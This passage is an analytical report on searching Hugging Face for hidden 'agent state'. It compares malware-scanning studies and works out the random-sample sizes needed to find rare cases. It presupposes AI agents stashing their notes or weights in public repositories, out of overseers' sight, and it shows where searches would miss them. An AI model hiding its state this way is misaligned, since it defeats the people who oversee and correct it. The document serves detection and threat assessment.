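No one has published a hub-wide search for agent state. The nearest precedent is scanning for malicious code, which several companies and research teams have done on a similar scale. Hugging Face itself runs every file in a repository through a malware scanner at each commit, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. In October 2025 it added a second service, VirusTotal (2025), whose results appear next to the files. xcid and bquintero, in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, put the coverage at more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories. (Both names are usernames.)

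So a company that already stores the whole hub can read all of it. *Models Are Codes* describes the best-documented attempt by outsiders. Its scanner ran for three months on a copy of Hugging Face at the Chinese company Ant Group. It covered 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets. The copy was on a cloud server with 256 TB of disk, and the scanner ran on a separate machine with two 64-core processors.

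All of this material came to 179.4 TB, or about 200 MB per repository, which is far too little for complete copies. Public models took up over 14 PB in early 2025 after growing nearly sixfold in a year, so they must already have exceeded 2 PB in July 2024. The scan probably left out most of the weights. That is reasonable in a search for code, but a search for hidden weights would fail without them.

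The scanner first looked for functions that malicious code often uses and found 4,639 uses of them. One common Python function accounted for 91% of these, and the researchers found no malicious use of it. After further analysis and manual review, they confirmed 91 malicious models and 9 malicious datasets. Some of the samples the scanner flagged were demonstrations by security researchers.

Commercial scanners have raised far more alerts. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million repositories, about nine in ten of those then public. It found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or 3.7% of the repositories. An earlier Protect AI scan of more than 400,000 models had found 3,354 (0.8%) that could run arbitrary code. The two shares aren't comparable, because the company added new kinds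 of checks between the scans.

Most such alerts don't point to an attack. Protect AI deliberately flags any model that can run code when loaded, whatever the code is for. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious. JFrog (2025), a software company, examined every model that Hugging Face's pickle scanner had marked "unsafe" and concluded that more than 96% were false positives. JFrog was promoting its own scanner, so its figure may be too high. It also reported 25 malicious models that other scanners had missed.

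| Scan | What it covered | Alerts | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Models Are Codes* | 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets | 4,639 uses of risky functions | 91 models and 9 datasets |
| Protect AI | 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 models | Not given |
| JFrog | Models marked "unsafe" on Hugging Face | Not given | Under 4% |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* | 77,974 model files from 40,162 repositories | 23 | 23 |
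| Zhao and colleagues | 120,000 GitHub repositories | 1,553 | 564 previously unknown, 502 false |

(The other 487 of Zhao and colleagues' alerts were presumably for malicious repositories that somebody had already reported.)

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* has by far the best record, because it assesses files by what they do. Its program loads each model in an isolated environment and raises an alert if the model does something that loading shouldn't require, such as running a system command. The researchers checked all 23 alerts by hand and found malicious behaviour each time.

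The sample included only PyTorch and Keras models last updated in 2025. It excluded files larger than 16 GiB, to save computing power, and 10,815 files that needed extra software to run. The program raised no false alarms on about 78,000 files, but this doesn't prove that it never makes mistakes. Even if the true error rate were as high as 1 in 26,000, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in a sample that size. At that rate, a search of 2.96 million files would produce about 114 false alarms.

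A search for agent state would be harder than any of these scans. The 10 cases assumed above, at 1 in 296,000, are much rarer than the 91 malicious models, at about 1 in 7,800. Malicious code also has to do something recognisable when it runs, unlike an agent's notes or weights.

### How large a random sample would have to be

A searcher who can't inspect everything might inspect a random sample instead. If T of the N models contain hidden state and the searcher picks n at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is very close to

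1 − (1 − n ÷ N)^T.

With 10 cases among 2.96 million models, a sample of 4,023 has a chance of

1 − (1 − 4,023 ÷ 2,960,000)^10 ≈ 1.4%.

A 95% chance of finding at least one case requires a sample of about 766,000 models, more than a quarter of the hub. The sample can be smaller if the hub contains more cases.

| Models with hidden state | Sample for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,812,000 |
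| 10 | 766,000 |
| 100 | 87,000 |
| 1,000 | 8,900 |

These sample sizes are correct only if the searcher recognises hidden state every time they see it. If they notice it only half the time, searching the sample of 766,000 gives a 75% chance of finding it instead of 95%.

The sample of 4,023 comes from *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024), which examined how many models use unsafe file formats. The researchers listed all 555,755 public models in March 2024, but analysing every one would have taken too much computing power, so they took the 4,023 most downloaded. They stated that this sample size gives 98% confidence with a 2% margin of error.

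For a random sample, that would be correct. The usual formula gives a margin of

2.33 × √(0.25 ÷ 4,023) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points,

where 2.33 is the value for 98% confidence and 0.25 covers the least favourable case, a share of 50%. But the formula works only if every model has the same chance of selection. Here the 4,023 most downloaded models were certain to be in the sample and the other 551,732 had no chance at all.

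Popular models also differ from the rest by much more than 2 points. For example, nearly all of the 500 most downloaded models have a card, compared with two-thirds of all models on the hub. The results from Casey and colleagues therefore describe the models that most people download well, but their margin of error for the whole hub is unknown. The problem is worse in a search for hidden state, because a repository that nobody visits can't be among the most downloaded. A searcher who inspected only the top 4,023 would probably find nothing, whether the rest of the hub held 10 cases or 10,000.

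Even a correct margin of 2 points is useless for something this rare, since 2% of the hub is 59,200 models. A random sample with no cases in it gives a tighter limit. If the true share were 3 ÷ n, a sample of n models would come up empty about 5% of the time, so a searcher who finds nothing can be 95% confident that the share is lower than that. For 4,023 models the limit is

3 ÷ 4,023 × 2,960,000 ≈ 2,200 models.

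At 10 minutes per model, this search would take one person about 17 weeks. As long as that person can recognise hidden agent state, the search would show that such state is not common on the hub, but not whether there are 2,000 cases or none.
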